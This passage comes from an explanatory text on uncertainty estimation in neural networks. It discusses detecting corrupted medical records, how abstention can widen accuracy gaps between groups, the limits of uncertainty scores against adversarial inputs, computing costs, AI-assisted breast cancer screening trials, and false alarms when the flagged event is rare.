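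Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a data-entry error might. For most neural networks, larger errors made the corrupted records harder to detect. The AUROC fell well below 0.5, which means the models tended to be more certain about the corrupted records than about the correct ones. This fits the earlier proof that ReLU networks become more confident far from the training data.

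The exceptions included two simple models that learn what ordinary records look like and don't predict deaths. Variational inference also did well, but it predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it detected the errors because it had not learned the task properly. A hospital can catch such errors more easily by checking that each measurement is physically possible before the network uses it.

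### Better on average, worse for some

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for a small group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this with five data sets in which networks learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

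Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the networks abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-off group fell in a task about hair colour in photographs. On the X-rays and two other data sets, the worst-off group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In a task about pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. Dropout gave similar results.

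Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence, which is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases nearest zero. Suppose signed confidence follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in both and a mean of 1 in the larger group and −0.25 in the smaller. Without abstention, the network is right on 84% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller. If it answers only when the signed confidence is at least 1 or at most −1, its accuracy on the cases it answers is 96% in the larger group and 32% in the smaller. If the larger group has nine times as many people, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, so a hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would see an improvement.

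Their remedy is to train the network to perform well on the group where it does worst. After this training, abstention raised accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels during training, so someone must already know which groups are at risk. Testing abstention separately in each group requires the same knowledge, but only the test sample needs group labels.

### Manipulated inputs and limited time

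An attacker may also alter an input on purpose, as in the adversarial attacks described earlier. The uncertainty score is calculated from the same input as the prediction, so the attacker may be able to find changes that alter the prediction but keep the score low. A low score is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an input, and good results on blurred images or unfamiliar classes don't show resistance to a deliberate attack. An independent source, such as a second type of sensor, gives better protection because the attacker would have to manipulate both inputs.

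Computing time limits which methods a system can use. Band and colleagues needed about 100 days of computing on TPUs and 20 on GPUs to tune, train and evaluate their methods. Once trained, their ensemble of three dropout networks makes 15 passes for each scan, which a clinic can easily wait for. In a car, if one pass takes 20 milliseconds, 15 passes in sequence take 0.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers nine metres. Running the passes in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware in every car.

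### How people respond to flags

Breast screening offers recent evidence from clinical use, although the systems act on a score for the likelihood of cancer, not on an uncertainty estimate. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes three ways to add a network. The network can replace one reader, mark suspicious areas for both readers, or sort the cases before people read them, which is the closest of the three to selective prediction.

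In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 90% of the examinations in the AI-supported group went to one radiologist instead of two. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the results for the trial's 80,033 participants. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar pattern in Denmark, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the workload fell by about a third.

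These results show that a network's score can safely direct radiologists' attention in the programmes where researchers tested it, but not whether it would be safe with a new type of scanner or a different population. A person still read every examination in the Swedish trial, which limited the harm a misleadingly low score could do.

The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a network as an extra check. The network flagged 1,345 cases (12.4%) for another human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women for further tests, which found 11 cancers. With a stricter threshold, the network would have flagged 896 cases, 449 fewer, including 10 of the 11 cancers.

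Reviewers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, and they did so faster than they decided on recalls. The researchers interpret this as a sign that senior readers could critically assess the network's output and override it. But readers who had come to expect false alarms would also dismiss flags quickly. Only follow-up of the women whose flags were dismissed can show how many cancers the reviewers missed.

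False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose a car's monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones, and one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 scenes, it correctly flags 95, misses 5 and raises 999 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms are false. The AUROC does not reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar scenes are. A driver who has to take over each time may soon start ignoring the alarms, including the real ones.
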